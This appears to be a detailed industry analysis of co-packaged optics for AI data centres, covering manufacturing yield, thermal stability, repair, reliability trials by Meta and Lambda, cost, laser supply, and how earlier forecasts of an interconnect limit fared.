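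Data movement could become a tighter limit than power by 2030 if batch sizes grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that sites of 1 to 5 GW could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Most of that range is above the original threshold of 2 × 10²⁸, but all of it is below the 3 × 10³⁰ threshold implied by the newer batch-size measurement. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run as of October 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of the lower threshold.

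Inside a scale-up domain, the interconnect becomes a limit before electricity or chip supply does. Copper confines the domain to one or two racks, which use a tiny fraction of a large site's electricity and chips. The interconnect therefore already limits how many accelerators can work as one machine when running mixture-of-experts models or generating long answers.

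## What stands in the way of denser optics: yield, heat, repair and lasers

Optical links could extend scale-up domains beyond copper's two-metre reach, but only if suppliers can mass-produce co-packaged optics (CPO) engines and operators can keep them running. In June 2026, *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported fears of further delay because of inconsistent manufacturing yields. That same week, SemiAnalysis warned institutional investors that the CPO rollout might slip, and shares in American optical companies fell (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 警告 CPO 推出時程恐延宕 光通訊慘綠*, 2026).

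Nvidia announced full production of its Spectrum-X co-packaged switches in May. But in late July, TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported that Nvidia was shipping to select partners and that Broadcom's shipments were limited.

### Thirty-six engines on one package

Yield is the share of manufactured parts that work. If a package holds 36 optical engines and each works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all 36 work with probability *p*³⁶. Nvidia's Spectrum-X package has 36 engines but needs only 32, so it can tolerate up to four failures, which makes its yield much higher than if it needed all 36.

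| Share of engines that work | Good packages, if all 36 must work | Good packages, if any 32 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 71% |
| 95% | 16% | 97% |
| 98% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that any spare can replace any faulty engine and that faults are independent. Its figures would be too optimistic if a bad batch or a warped substrate spoiled several engines at once.

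At a 1% fault rate, a factory making pluggable modules discards 1% of them. The same fault rate per engine would spoil 30% of packages that have 36 engines and no spares, and most of those packages would have only one faulty engine. Patel and colleagues put the price of a 3.2 Tb/s engine at about $1,000. If the builder had to scrap every faulty package, the engines for each working one would cost about $52,000 instead of $36,000, not counting the lost switch chips.

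Suppliers can avoid much of this waste by testing engines before attaching them. Then *p* depends only on faults that the tests miss or that assembly introduces. *CPO testing faces hurdles from Insertion 1 to 4* (Wang, 2026) reports that each of the four test stages still has its own difficulties, and that the move to testing every part should speed up in 2027.

Fibres make high yield harder to achieve. Each Spectrum-X engine needs 32 data fibres, or 1,152 for the package. If each fibre had an independent 99.9% chance of being properly aligned, only 32% of packages would have no misaligned fibres. Suppliers attach fibres in arrays, so faults would cluster and more packages would have none, but alignment would still need to be very reliable. Roger Liang, chairman of the cable and connector maker BizLink, said that fibre assembly, heat and reliability, rather than production capacity, were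 holding back mass deployment (Tu (2026), in *BizLink's CPO breakthrough hits the hard part*).

TrendForce puts more weight on capacity, for reasons 许 explains in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货，光引擎良率、先进封装产能成关键因素*. Few suppliers can make optical engines in volume, and new silicon photonics factories take a long time to build. TSMC's COUPE process also competes with AI chips for advanced packaging capacity, so making more optics could leave less of it for accelerators. The two views are compatible, since Liang sells fibre assemblies and TrendForce is describing the engines they attach to. Low yield also reduces the useful output of existing capacity.

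The first deployments need few engines. A 10,000-GPU cluster takes only 216 co-packaged switches, according to *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* by the Chinese WeChat publication 未尽研究 (2026). If each switch has 72 engines, as Nvidia's first InfiniBand model does, the cluster needs 15,552. EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028* reports that TrendForce expects suppliers to ship 62.9 million co-packaged and near-packaged engines that year, enough for about 4,000 such networks. A supplier could serve the first few clusters with yields far too low for the volumes TrendForce expects.

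### How two degrees can spoil a signal

An engine that passes every test can still stop working when its temperature changes. A 2 °C change shifts a micro-ring's resonance by 0.16 nanometres, nearly half the 0.35-nanometre band over which a typical ring responds.

The ring removes light near its resonance, so a graph of transmitted light against wavelength has a dip. Designers set the laser's wavelength on one side of the dip, where a small voltage changes the brightness most. If the dip has a simple shape and is 0.35 nanometres wide at half its depth, the steepest point is about 0.1 nanometres from the centre. If the dip then drifts 0.16 nanometres towards the laser, the laser is on the opposite slope, and a voltage that brightened the light now dims it. If the dip drifts the same distance the other way, the voltage has less than half its former effect. The four brightness levels crowd together,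 and the receiver starts to misread them.

Heaters and control loops exist to prevent this, but they have to keep up with changes in heat from the neighboring accelerator, which can give off more than a kilowatt and whose power rises and falls with its workload. Buscaino, Chen and colleagues (2021) warned in *External vs. Integrated Light Sources for Intra-Data Center Co-Packaged Optical Interfaces* that nearby hot electronics can reduce the performance and reliability of co-packaged optics. TSMC's plan for much denser engines would put them on the interposer beside the processor. This would raise density by shortening the wires, but it would also bring the rings closer to the heat.

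### What fails along with an engine

A technician can replace a failed pluggable module in seconds, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*. Usually only one link is down in the meantime. Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s Bailly switch has eight 6.4 Tb/s engines, according to Converge Digest, so each engine carries eight 800 Gb/s ports. A failed engine could take down all eight, and if the repair means removing the switch, the other 56 ports go down as well.

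Each removable laser module also serves several ports. Nvidia's 144-port switch has 18 modules, one for every eight ports, so a fault in one may interrupt several links even if a technician can fix it quickly.

In the scale-out network, software can usually route traffic around a lost link. A failure would be worse if the optical engine were in the accelerator's own package. If the engine could not be replaced, the operator might have to discard a working accelerator.

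### The case that packaging matters more than energy

Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that packaging, rather than energy per bit or bandwidth density, now limits how far optical links can scale. As optics move closer to the processor, more parts from different factories share a package, and their yields multiply, which lowers the yield of the whole package. The optics also share the processor's heat, which is especially hard to remove when chips are stacked. A fault that once affected only a link now affects the whole package, and buyers can no longer upgrade optics separately, even though accelerators and optical parts improve on different schedules.

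Yi and Wilkerson would therefore judge designs by measures such as "yield-adjusted bandwidth". For example, a package design with twice the normal bandwidth but a 40% yield supplies less usable bandwidth per package started than an ordinary design with a 90% yield. They would also accept slightly less efficient links to get stable temperatures, standard interfaces and easier repairs.

Their article is a perspective with no experiment and no measured yields or failure rates, so it can't show at what density packaging would become the limit. A 10 mW heater adds only 0.05 pJ/bit to a 200 Gb/s lane, while co-packaging saves about 15 pJ/bit compared with a pluggable. For current products, then, their suggestion that the energy needed to stabilise temperatures could cancel the savings from shorter wires looks weak. The supply reports of 2026 better support their point about yield. Meta has published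 measurements of reliability.

### Meta's test of 15 switches

Meta ran 15 Bailly switches in a laboratory and compared them with pluggable modules. It published results for about 1 million port-hours, then presented results for 15 million at a European optics conference in 2025. Most of the figures below come from Patel and colleagues. The running time for pluggables comes from Converge Digest's report on a talk by Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure.

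| | Co-packaged | Pluggable |
|---|---|---|
| Power per 800 Gb/s | 5.4 W | 15 W |
| Running time | 15 million port-hours | About 2 million module-hours |
| Mean time between failures | 2.6 million device-hours | 0.5–1 million device-hours |
| Equivalent failures per year | 0.34% | 0.9–1.8% |

A port-hour here is one 400 Gb/s port running for one hour. Each switch has 128 such ports, so 15 switches accumulate 1,920 port-hours every hour. Reaching 15 million takes about 325 days, and the first million takes about 22. Broadcom (2025) advertised that first million as free of "link flaps", brief interruptions that can stall a training job, and noted that Meta's laboratory was hot. The links also rarely came near the limit of error correction, which can repair up to 15 faulty symbols in each block of data. Meta saw a block with more than 10 only once.

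Port-hours are a reasonable way to estimate how often random faults occur. But a mean of 2.6 million hours per failure implies only about six failures in 15 million port-hours, and with so few, the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. Dividing 2.6 million by the 550,000 hours that Meta reports worldwide for this type of pluggable gives roughly Alduino's fivefold improvement. Compared with the best pluggable figure, the improvement is 2.6-fold.

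Even so, a difference of that size would matter in a large cluster. Lambda's example 128,000-GPU data centre has about 655,000 transceivers in its switches, equivalent to 1.3 million ports of 400 Gb/s. About 57 ports would fail every day at 550,000 hours between failures, compared with about 12 at 2.6 million hours.

The test was too short to show how the optics age. The mean of 2.6 million hours is nearly 300 years, but no port ran for even a year. The ports were also not independent samples, because 1,920 of them shared 120 engines and 15 switches. Patel and colleagues add that a working data centre may have larger temperature swings and more dust, and that the next generation will use a different type of optical link. They want trials with thousands of switches before buyers commit billions of dollars.

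Co-packaged links could fail less often than pluggables and still lose more ports if some failures take down a whole switch. Suppose they fail a fifth as often, but a share *u* of their failures takes down all 64 ports of a switch instead of one. The average failure then takes down 1 + 63*u* ports. Co-packaging loses fewer ports overall only if 1 + 63*u* is less than 5, which means *u* must be below about 6%. Longer repairs to co-packaged links would lower that threshold.

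Alduino said that Meta had seen no unserviceable failures in 15 million port-hours. That is encouraging, but if there were six failures in all, the true share of failures that are unserviceable could be as high as 39% and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. Patel and colleagues quote an unserviceable failure rate of 0.06%. One failure in 15 million port-hours is 0.06% per port per year, so their figure may be a cautious upper estimate rather than a count.

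Alduino considered part failures less important than whether links stay up, since firmware errors and brief resets can also interrupt training. Meta had not yet decided whether to deploy co-packaged optics widely.

Spare channels could make engines more tolerant of faults. Kohli and Teissier expect a micro-LED link with 15% spare emitters to have fewer than 10 failures per billion hours. For a link of 512 slow VCSELs, they put the worst case at about 100. Meta's results correspond to about 385 for co-packaged optics and 1,000 to 2,000 for pluggables. Kohli and Teissier's figures are projections based mainly on the light emitters, while Meta measured complete links. Microsoft has shown that a link can switch to a spare channel and correct the errors while it keeps running.

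### Lambda's cluster of 10,000 GPUs

On 16 November 2026, Lambda announced that Nvidia's co-packaged switches were connecting more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its campus in Quebec. The companies call this the first large-scale deployment to run production AI workloads (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

Lambda compared the switches with pluggable optics on networks of three sizes. The announcement, Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, gives these results:

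| Measure | Co-packaged compared with pluggable |
|---|---|
| Throughput | Identical |
| Latency within a rack | 3.8% lower |
| Latency across a pod, the largest group tested | 10.1% lower |
| Median temperature of the optics | 36 °C, against 51 °C |

One would expect equal throughput, since the ports run at the same speed. Lower latency helps with short exchanges, although part of the delay between GPUs comes from the GPUs themselves.

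The temperatures suggest that moving optics next to a switch chip doesn't necessarily make them hotter, but the new switches are liquid-cooled, so the comparison reflects the cooling as well as the position of the optics. A median also doesn't show brief changes that can detune a ring. However, Lambda reported a more stable signal than with pluggables, which suggests that the control loops work well in a switch, though keeping an optical engine stable beside an accelerator would be harder.

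The same announcement also includes Nvidia's claim of "up to 15x" higher reliability, in the text and in a quotation from Nvidia's Gilad Shainer, but gives no failure counts or running times. Rojas attributes the claim to Nvidia, whereas 未尽研究 lists it among Lambda's measurements. Nvidia's figure has changed over time. NVIDIA (2025) claimed 10 times higher resiliency for its co-packaged switches, and NVIDIA gives 10 times the mean time between incidents for Spectrum-X.

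Nvidia also claims to use a quarter as many lasers, which could explain part of the gain. If each laser were as reliable as before, there would be a quarter as many laser failures. But the remaining lasers have to be brighter, and brighter lasers degrade faster, so most of a 15-fold gain would have to come from other changes.

Lambda's cluster could soon provide much better evidence. If it has the 216 switches that 未尽研究 gives for a cluster of this size, it contains the equivalent of about 62,000 ports of 400 Gb/s. In ten days it would accumulate 15 million port-hours, as many as Meta's whole test.

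### Near-packaged optics as a hedge

Near-packaged optics (NPO) keep the engines replaceable by putting them on a separate substrate. If one of 36 engines is faulty, the builder can replace it and keep the other 35 and the processor. An operator can do the same years later, but still has to open the machine. The separate substrate also keeps the engines further from the processor's heat.

However, the chip then needs a stronger SerDes to drive the signal across roughly 15 cm of board. NPO also can't use a dense interface such as UCIe, which works only inside a package, so data still leaves the chip at 0.2 to 0.4 Tb/s per millimetre of edge. NPO therefore reduces the manufacturing risk but doesn't relieve the shortage of shoreline.

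Several large companies have chosen near-packaged optics (NPO) anyway. TrendForce (2026) reports that Amazon is working with several suppliers, including STMicroelectronics on NPO, while some smaller cloud companies prefer to buy Nvidia's complete co-packaged systems. 未尽研究 writes that Huawei launched the first large accelerator system with NPO in September 2026, and that Alibaba introduced one with a related design at about the same time. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* that analysts now expect NPO to ship in volume until the end of the decade.

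SemiAnalysis treats NPO as a temporary step, but Yi and Wilkerson expect operators to keep using a mixture, with fully co-packaged engines only where bandwidth and delay matter most. Patel and colleagues call on-board optics, an older compromise that mounts the engine on the main circuit board, the "worst of both worlds". A buyer who wants easy repairs above all could also choose denser pluggables such as XPO.

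### Cost and laser supply

Co-packaged optics can cost less to make than pluggable transceivers without costing the buyer less. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers for a 144-port switch cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, compared with $72,000 for generic pluggables. But if the switch maker adds a 60% gross margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the co-packaged parts. In their model of a cluster with three switch layers, co-packaging cuts spending on transceivers by 86% but raises spending on switches by 81%. Overall, networking costs fall by 31% and the cluster's total cost falls by 3%, or by 7% if the operator can also remove a switch layer. The baseline appears to use Nvidia's own transceivers, which cost more than generic ones, so an operator who already buys generic pluggables would save less and might save nothing. Co-packaging also ties the price of the optics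 to one switch vendor, while transceiver makers compete with one another. A few percent is a small saving in return for less bargaining power and harder repairs, and Patel and colleagues don't expect the largest cloud companies to adopt co-packaged scale-out switches quickly.

Laser supply affects pluggables as well as co-packaged optics, because most of the lasers in both are made from indium phosphide. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* attributes the shortage to a lack of capacity for growing crystal layers on indium phosphide wafers and long waits for the machines needed to do it. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell in 2026 and signed multi-year purchase agreements with the first two. In November, Marvell announced plans to buy Lumentum. In the scale-out network, Nvidia's fourfold reduction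 in the number of lasers should ease the shortage if suppliers can make enough high-power ones. Replacing copper in the scale-up network would create large new demand. If one laser feeds four lanes of 200 Gb/s, each Rubin GPU would need 18 lasers for its own NVLink traffic and another 18 at the switch end, or 36 million lasers for a million GPUs. Patel and colleagues doubted that the supply chain could deliver tens of millions of co-packaged endpoints in time for Rubin Ultra in 2027, and expect large-scale adoption to begin with Feynman.

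## How earlier forecasts of an interconnect limit turned out

The latest of many expected starting dates for co-packaged optics (CPO) is 2028, when Nvidia's Feynman generation is due. Patel and colleagues repeat an industry saying that CPO has been just around the corner for two decades.

Some forecasts give a year or product generation by which existing links will no longer be good enough. Hong Hou, who ran Intel's silicon photonics business, wrote in *Industry-First Co-Packaged Optics Ethernet Switch Solution with Intel Silicon Photonics* (2020) that pluggable modules could not reach the density that future switches would need. He expected his business to be able to deliver a replacement within two switch generations, or about four years. Other forecasts predict only that demand will eventually require something new. Hock Tan, for example, said that silicon photonics is inevitable but "not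 anytime soon." Because his forecast has no date, it can hardly turn out wrong, but it also doesn't help an operator decide what to buy next year.

The oldest forecast in the table below comes from a 2008 study for DARPA, the US defence research agency, on building an exaflop computer (10¹⁸ operations per second). The others concern optics. In March 2019, Microsoft and Facebook (2019) founded a group to write common specifications for co-packaged optics (CPO) and named the 51 Tb/s switch generation as the "tipping point" for its adoption. Gazettabyte reported a more cautious view from a panel, including Robert Stone of Broadcom, at a conference that month. The research firm LightCounting gave dates in two Lightwave articles, *Expect co-packaged optics deployments in 2022* (2020) and, a year later, *800G Ethernet transceivers become most popular module in mega data centers*.

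| Forecaster | Expectation | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA study, 2008 | Existing technology could not deliver an exaflop on 20 MW by 2015 | The first exaflop machine arrived in 2022 and drew 21 MW | Right |
| Microsoft and Facebook, 2019 | The industry turns to CPO with 51 Tb/s switches | Operators mostly used pluggables | Missed |
| Stone and the panel, 2019 | Pluggables last through 25.6 and 51.2 Tb/s switches | They did | Right |
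| Hou, 2020 | Intel can deliver CPO within two switch generations | Intel stopped developing the switch chips in 2023 | Missed |
| LightCounting, 2020 | CPO products on sale in 2022, mainly for AI and scientific clusters by 2025 | The first large AI cluster with CPO arrived in 2026 | Right market, too early |
| LightCounting, 2021 | CPO in cloud data centres from 2024 | Meta was still testing it in a laboratory in 2025 | Missed |
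| Supporters of linear pluggables (LPO), 2023 | Pluggables lose their DSPs | Most still have them | Missed so far |

### The exascale study

Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led the DARPA study. His group concluded that no combination of technologies mature at the time could reach an exaflop on 20 MW by 2015. Their most aggressive design needed about 67 MW. They also concluded that data movement would be harder to make efficient than arithmetic.

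Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed an exaflop in 2022 on 21 MW. That is about a third of the power of the study's 67 MW design, but Frontier arrived seven years after the study's target date of 2015. The most efficient supercomputer of 2015 did about 7 billion operations per second per watt. At that rate an exaflop would have taken about 140 MW, so even the 67 MW design was optimistic for 2015.

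Frontier's designers got there with more efficient processors, memory stacked close beside them, and a network with little bandwidth relative to the machine's computing power. Moving data over long distances still took energy, but the designers avoided much of that by moving less data. Each of Frontier's roughly 9,400 nodes can do about 190 trillion operations a second but send only 100 gigabytes a second into the network, or one byte for every 1,900 operations. At 20 pJ/bit, a full layer of optical links with that bandwidth would use about 0.3 MW, or 1.4% of the machine's power.

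This is also the clearest case of people acting on a warning. The US Department of Energy paid chip and computer makers to work on the problem, including $258 million in 2017 to six companies. One was AMD, which made Frontier's processors. It is hard to say how much of the improvement would have come anyway, since AMD and Nvidia had commercial reasons to make efficient GPUs.

### Why pluggables outlasted their deadline

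The case against pluggables in 2019 was reasonable. Lightwave's *Microsoft, Facebook form Co-Packaged Optics Collaboration* (2019) described a common view at industry events that future switches would need faster signals than copper traces on a circuit board could carry. The front panel was also a constraint, because one rack unit held 32 modules of 400 Gb/s, or 12.8 Tb/s in total, and switch capacity was doubling every two years.

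Designers made switches two units tall to fit 64 modules on the front panel, then doubled the speed of each module to 800 Gb/s, for a total of 51.2 Tb/s. Doubling the speed again, to 1.6 Tb/s per module, fits a 102.4 Tb/s switch into the same space. Instead of traces on the board, designers could use "fly-over" cables, which carry the signal above the board from the switch chip to the front panel. Gazettabyte already listed these cables among the improvements to pluggables in March 2020.

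Stone had expected something like this. He thought the heat and power problems would take hard work to solve but were not matters of fundamental physics. At 25.6 and 51.2 Tb/s, he expected CPO to save money and power but not to be necessary, and he said designers keep to what they know unless a new technology solves a problem they can't otherwise solve. He was less sure about the next generation, where he thought CPO would become compelling but the concentrated heat would probably require water cooling. Nvidia's co-packaged switches are indeed liquid-cooled.

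Improvements in pluggable modules also worked against Hou's forecast. The optical tiles in Intel's 2020 demonstration each drew 35 W for 1.6 Tb/s, or about 22 pJ/bit. A 400 Gb/s pluggable of the time used about 25 pJ/bit, so the optics alone saved only about 12%, although Intel expected 30% once it counted the simpler electrical link. By 2023, 800 Gb/s pluggables used 20 to 21 pJ/bit. An operator who waited three years could have matched the tile's energy per bit without changing how the data centre worked.

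Some large buyers never accepted the deadline. Google and Alibaba said in 2020 that they preferred pluggables because they were flexible and easy to maintain. At a later industry summit that Converge Digest covered, Hong Liu of Google said that pluggables could continue for several more generations, and mentioned 102.4 Tb/s switches. Andreas Bechtolsheim of Arista argued that CPO was a poor fit for Ethernet switches but might suit AI chips. Both positions have held up well.

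Pluggables survived only partly because people heeded the warning. People responded by putting money and engineers into CPO, but it was faster modules, taller switches and better cables that eased the limit, most of which module makers were already planning.

### The DSP that stayed

LPO worked as promised but did not replace DSP-based optics. In March 2023, SemiAnalysis called LPO a "tectonic shift" in the headline of an article about the threat to Marvell, a leading maker of DSPs. Loi Nguyen of Marvell told SemiAnalysis that year that LPO would not take off. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, now say he was right.

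Removing the DSP was attractive because the DSP uses about half of a module's power and accounts for 20 to 30% of the cost of the module's parts. But doing so would save only about 1.4% of a cluster's power, and the operator would depend more heavily on the switch's SerDes.

LPO may still spread. Huawei used it in its CloudMatrix system, and in a talk reported by Converge Digest, Bechtolsheim was still promoting both LPO and modules that drop the DSP in only one direction. He put the savings at 30 to 65% of the optics' power. The 2023 forecast was wrong about how much buyers would give up for a saving of that size.

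### Broadcom's claims and its shipments

Broadcom's forecasts of power savings have been more accurate than its statements about volume. According to Electronic Design, Broadcom said that Bailly, its 51.2 Tb/s co-packaged switch, used 5.5 W per 400 Gb/s, compared with 14 to 16 W for pluggable modules. Meta's test result of 5.4 W per 800 Gb/s suggests that Broadcom's figure was also meant to be per 800 Gb/s. Broadcom more often claims a 70% saving, which is slightly higher than the roughly 65% that Meta found.

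| Switch | Broadcom's description | Known status |
|---|---|---|
| Humboldt, 25.6 Tb/s, half of it optical | First-generation product | Largely a proof of concept |
| Bailly, 51.2 Tb/s | "Now in volume production" | Limited shipments in July 2026 |
| Davisson, 102.4 Tb/s | Shipping in October 2025 | Samples for early customers at that time |

APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) dates Bailly's unveiling to 2024. The phrase about volume production comes from Converge Digest's report on the launch of the next generation, and the July status comes from a TrendForce note in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. Both can be true if "volume production" means that a factory can build the switch repeatedly, regardless of how many are ordered. A reader who took it to mean wide adoption would have been more than a year early. Davisson's launch was similar. Converge Digest's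 *Broadcom Unveils 102.4 Tbps “Davisson” CPO Switch for AI Clusters* (2025) covered the announcement. Particle.news' *Broadcom Starts Shipping 102.4-Tbps Tomahawk 6 Davisson CPO Switch* explains below its headline that the shipments were samples for early-access customers.

Tan's statements on timing have been far more cautious than these product announcements. In the remarks reposted on SemiWiki, he put silicon photonics last, after copper and pluggables. Six months later, in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he still described copper as Broadcom's solution inside the rack, saying that the company's 200 and 400 Gb/s SerDes will drive co-packaged copper there. He also called Broadcom the "de facto standard" for products including CPO, lasers and the DSPs that CPO would remove.

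Broadcom therefore earns money whichever technology its customers choose. Networking brought in nearly 40% of its $10.8 billion of AI chip revenue that quarter, or about $4.3 billion. Tan's caution about CPO cost the company little, so it is weaker evidence than the same caution from someone who sold only CPO.

### Nvidia's changes of plan

In his March 2025 speech, Jensen Huang complained that pluggables would draw 180 MW in a million-GPU cluster and introduced co-packaged switches for the scale-out network. He then told journalists that he had no plans to connect GPUs directly this way, because copper was "orders of magnitude" more reliable (Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait* (2025)). This is consistent with Nvidia's reliability claims for CPO, which compare it with pluggables. Pluggables have lasers and DSPs that can fail, while a passive copper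 cable has neither.

Nvidia planned to release the switch's InfiniBand version in the second half of 2025 and its Ethernet version in the second half of 2026. 李 reports in *回应SemiAnalysis？* that Lambda announced in November 2025 that it had integrated Nvidia's photonic networking. In April 2026, the optical market research firm Cignal AI (2026) wrote that no CPO products were shipping in volume. Nvidia did not show the switch in Lambda's production cluster until June 2026. The InfiniBand switch thus reached its first customer roughly on time and took perhaps another half-year to reach production work.

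The Ethernet switch did better. Nvidia announced full production in May, ahead of its original window, and was shipping to selected partners by July. *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* reported full production again in August, with a claimed power efficiency five times that of pluggable networks, compared with the 3.5 times Huang had claimed in 2025.

Nvidia has changed its mind more often about the scale-up network:

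| When | Plan for NVLink |
|---|---|
| Early 2020s | Optical links between machines |
| March 2024 | Copper throughout the 72-GPU rack |
| March 2025 | Copper for 144 GPU packages in one rack, due in 2027 |
| March 2026 | Copper inside each rack and light between racks, for 576 GPUs |

At the summit mentioned above, Craig Thomson of Nvidia said the company was going ahead with NVLink over optics. Nvidia then found that it could fit 72 GPUs within copper's reach and dropped the idea for its main product. A forecast extrapolated from the summit would have been wrong by several years.

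The return to optics in 2026 is a smaller reversal than it appears, because Huang had rejected direct optical connections between GPUs and the new plan still has none. That may change with Feynman. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* cites a report by the Japanese publication Nikkei xTECH that Nvidia had originally expected to commercialise CPO by 2033 and brought the date forward to 2028. If this second-hand account is correct, the date is one of the few in this history to have moved earlier.

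The year 2028 also fits what Mark Wade, chief executive of the optical start-up Ayar Labs, told Reuters in March 2025. He said the move from copper might not come until 2028 or later, although he thought the industry would have little choice if it wanted ever-larger servers. His company had raised money by promising that move, so he had no obvious reason to make it sound distant.

### Too much CPO, too few pluggables

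Market researchers overestimated how soon co-packaged optics (CPO) would sell and underestimated sales of pluggable transceivers. LightCounting predicted in 2021 that sales of Ethernet connections, excluding CPO, would reach $6.8 billion in 2026 (Lightwave's *Ethernet transceivers sales set record in 2020, with more growth on horizon*). TechInsights' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO)* puts transceiver revenue at $9.7 billion in 2025. The two firms may count different products, but the forecast was clearly too low. AI brought much more traffic than expected, and pluggable transceivers carried nearly all of it.

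The boldest forecast came from Communications Industry Researchers (CIR). According to a Chinese-language listing, CIR's *Co-Packaged Optics in the AI Data Center* predicted that co-packaged optics (CPO) would be the dominant interconnect in AI data centres worldwide by 2026. Unless the claim was mistranslated, it was far off. Cignal AI had declined for ten years to publish any figures for CPO because it had no confidence that buyers would adopt it, and in hindsight its judgement was better than CIR's.

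Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted in January that Nvidia would ship 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged switches in 2026. In May, the manufacturer Foxconn gave a target of 10,000. At 144 ports each, 10,000 switches could connect about 290,000 GPUs in three-layer networks or 480,000 in two-layer ones. The largest announced deployment, Lambda's, needs only about 216 switches. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for Nvidia in June, so its January range was probably too high, though nobody has published a count for the year.

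The outlook for 2027 has also come down. 李 reports that Morgan Stanley expects suppliers to ship 6 to 7 million optical engines that year, while the market had expected 20 to 30 million. The bank blames slow growth in TSMC's capacity and low yields, which are 50 to 60% in chip bonding and 20 to 50% in later assembly. If those yields multiply, 10 to 30% of parts make it through both stages. Going from Morgan Stanley's 2027 figure to TrendForce's forecast of 62.9 million engines in 2028 would require at least a ninefold increase in one year, although TrendForce also counts near-packaged engines.

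Cignal AI now expects CPO growth to begin in 2027 and take off in 2029 or 2030, when scale-up systems arrive, with more than 25 million CPO ports a year by 2030. Cignal AI (2026) counts a port as the equivalent of a 1.6 or 3.2 Tb/s pluggable. A Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would need 18 ports of 1.6 Tb/s, counting both ends of each link, so 25 million ports of that size would serve about 1.4 million Rubin GPUs. LightCounting thinks scale-up CPO could exceed forecasts between 2028 and 2031, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*.

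IDTechEx's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) 2026-2036* forecasts that the market will grow 37% a year and exceed $20 billion by 2036, which implies about $860 million in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that a buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics in one switch, so $860 million would buy the optics for roughly 10,000 switches. If 2026 sales fall short of $860 million and the market still grows 37% a year, the forecast will be too high in every later year.

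TechInsights warns that transceivers in AI data centres will use more than 2.5 GW by 2030 if operators keep using today's pluggable modules. If optics still take 4 to 6% of a cluster's power, as they do now, the clusters would draw around 40 to 60 GW. Like Huang's 180 MW, the 2.5 GW figure mostly reflects how much computing the forecaster expects.

### Who gains from a forecast

Almost everyone who has forecast the end of copper or pluggables sells something whose value depends on whether the forecast is right. Intel was selling silicon photonics when Hou called CPO inevitable. Huang criticised pluggables in the speech that launched Nvidia's alternative, and defended copper in the part of the system where Nvidia was selling it. Cignal AI observes that Innolight and Eoptolink, which assemble pluggable modules, are promoting denser pluggables such as XPO because they would have little to offer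 in a closed CPO system.

A company's forecast usually favors its commercial interest, but that interest is a poor guide to whether the forecast will be right. Nguyen sold DSPs and correctly predicted that they would survive. Bechtolsheim sold switches with pluggable optics and was right about those. Microsoft and Facebook bought optics rather than selling them, and were wrong about the 51 Tb/s generation. Buyers have interests too, since a public commitment to a new technology encourages suppliers to invest in it and compete. Microsoft and Facebook stated openly in their 2019 announcement that they wanted to build a diverse group of suppliers, so the tipping point was partly a goal rather than just a forecast.

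Forecasts that went against the speaker's interest have been more accurate, though there are few of them. Stone said CPO was not essential at 51.2 Tb/s, even though Broadcom was preparing to sell it. Wade's date of 2028 or later looks reasonable so far.

Incumbents also had an advantage even when forecasts were equally honest, because a prediction that the old technology will survive one more generation needs only one of several workarounds to succeed. A new technology can take over on a given date only if its makers have solved the problems of yield, repair, standards and price by then, and every workaround for the old one fails or costs too much.

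### The argument that this time is different

Patel and colleagues accept this history but argue that AI has changed the situation. They say that AI networks will soon need more speed, range, density and reliability than transceivers can provide, and that for scale-up networks the remaining questions are when and how co-packaged optics (CPO) will be adopted. Large cloud companies are already committing to suppliers. The start-up Celestial AI expects annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2028, which Patel and colleagues think will come mainly from Amazon's Trainium 4. Cignal AI reports that Lumentum has received its largest order ever for the laser modules that CPO uses.

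CPO has improved a great deal since the failed forecasts. In 2020, Intel's tile used about 12% less optical energy than a pluggable. Broadcom's and Nvidia's current engines use about two-thirds less. Intel's tile lost out because pluggables kept improving, but they have improved by only about a fifth since 2020 and are now behind CPO.

The constraint has also changed since 2019, when the worry was front-panel space and designers could add more by making the switch taller. In scale-up networks, the constraint is now copper's two-metre reach.

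Similar signs existed in 2020, however, when CPO had a working demonstration, the backing of a large chipmaker, and two of the world's biggest buyers writing specifications. Cignal AI, which now thinks CPO may be imminent, also says that copper will be hard to replace in the scale-up network and that pluggables still work well in the scale-out network. Even Nvidia sells pluggable versions of its co-packaged switches. Patel and colleagues themselves say that wide adoption in scale-out networks would need either a dramatic cost advantage or a hard limit on the electrical link to the front panel, and neither has appeared.

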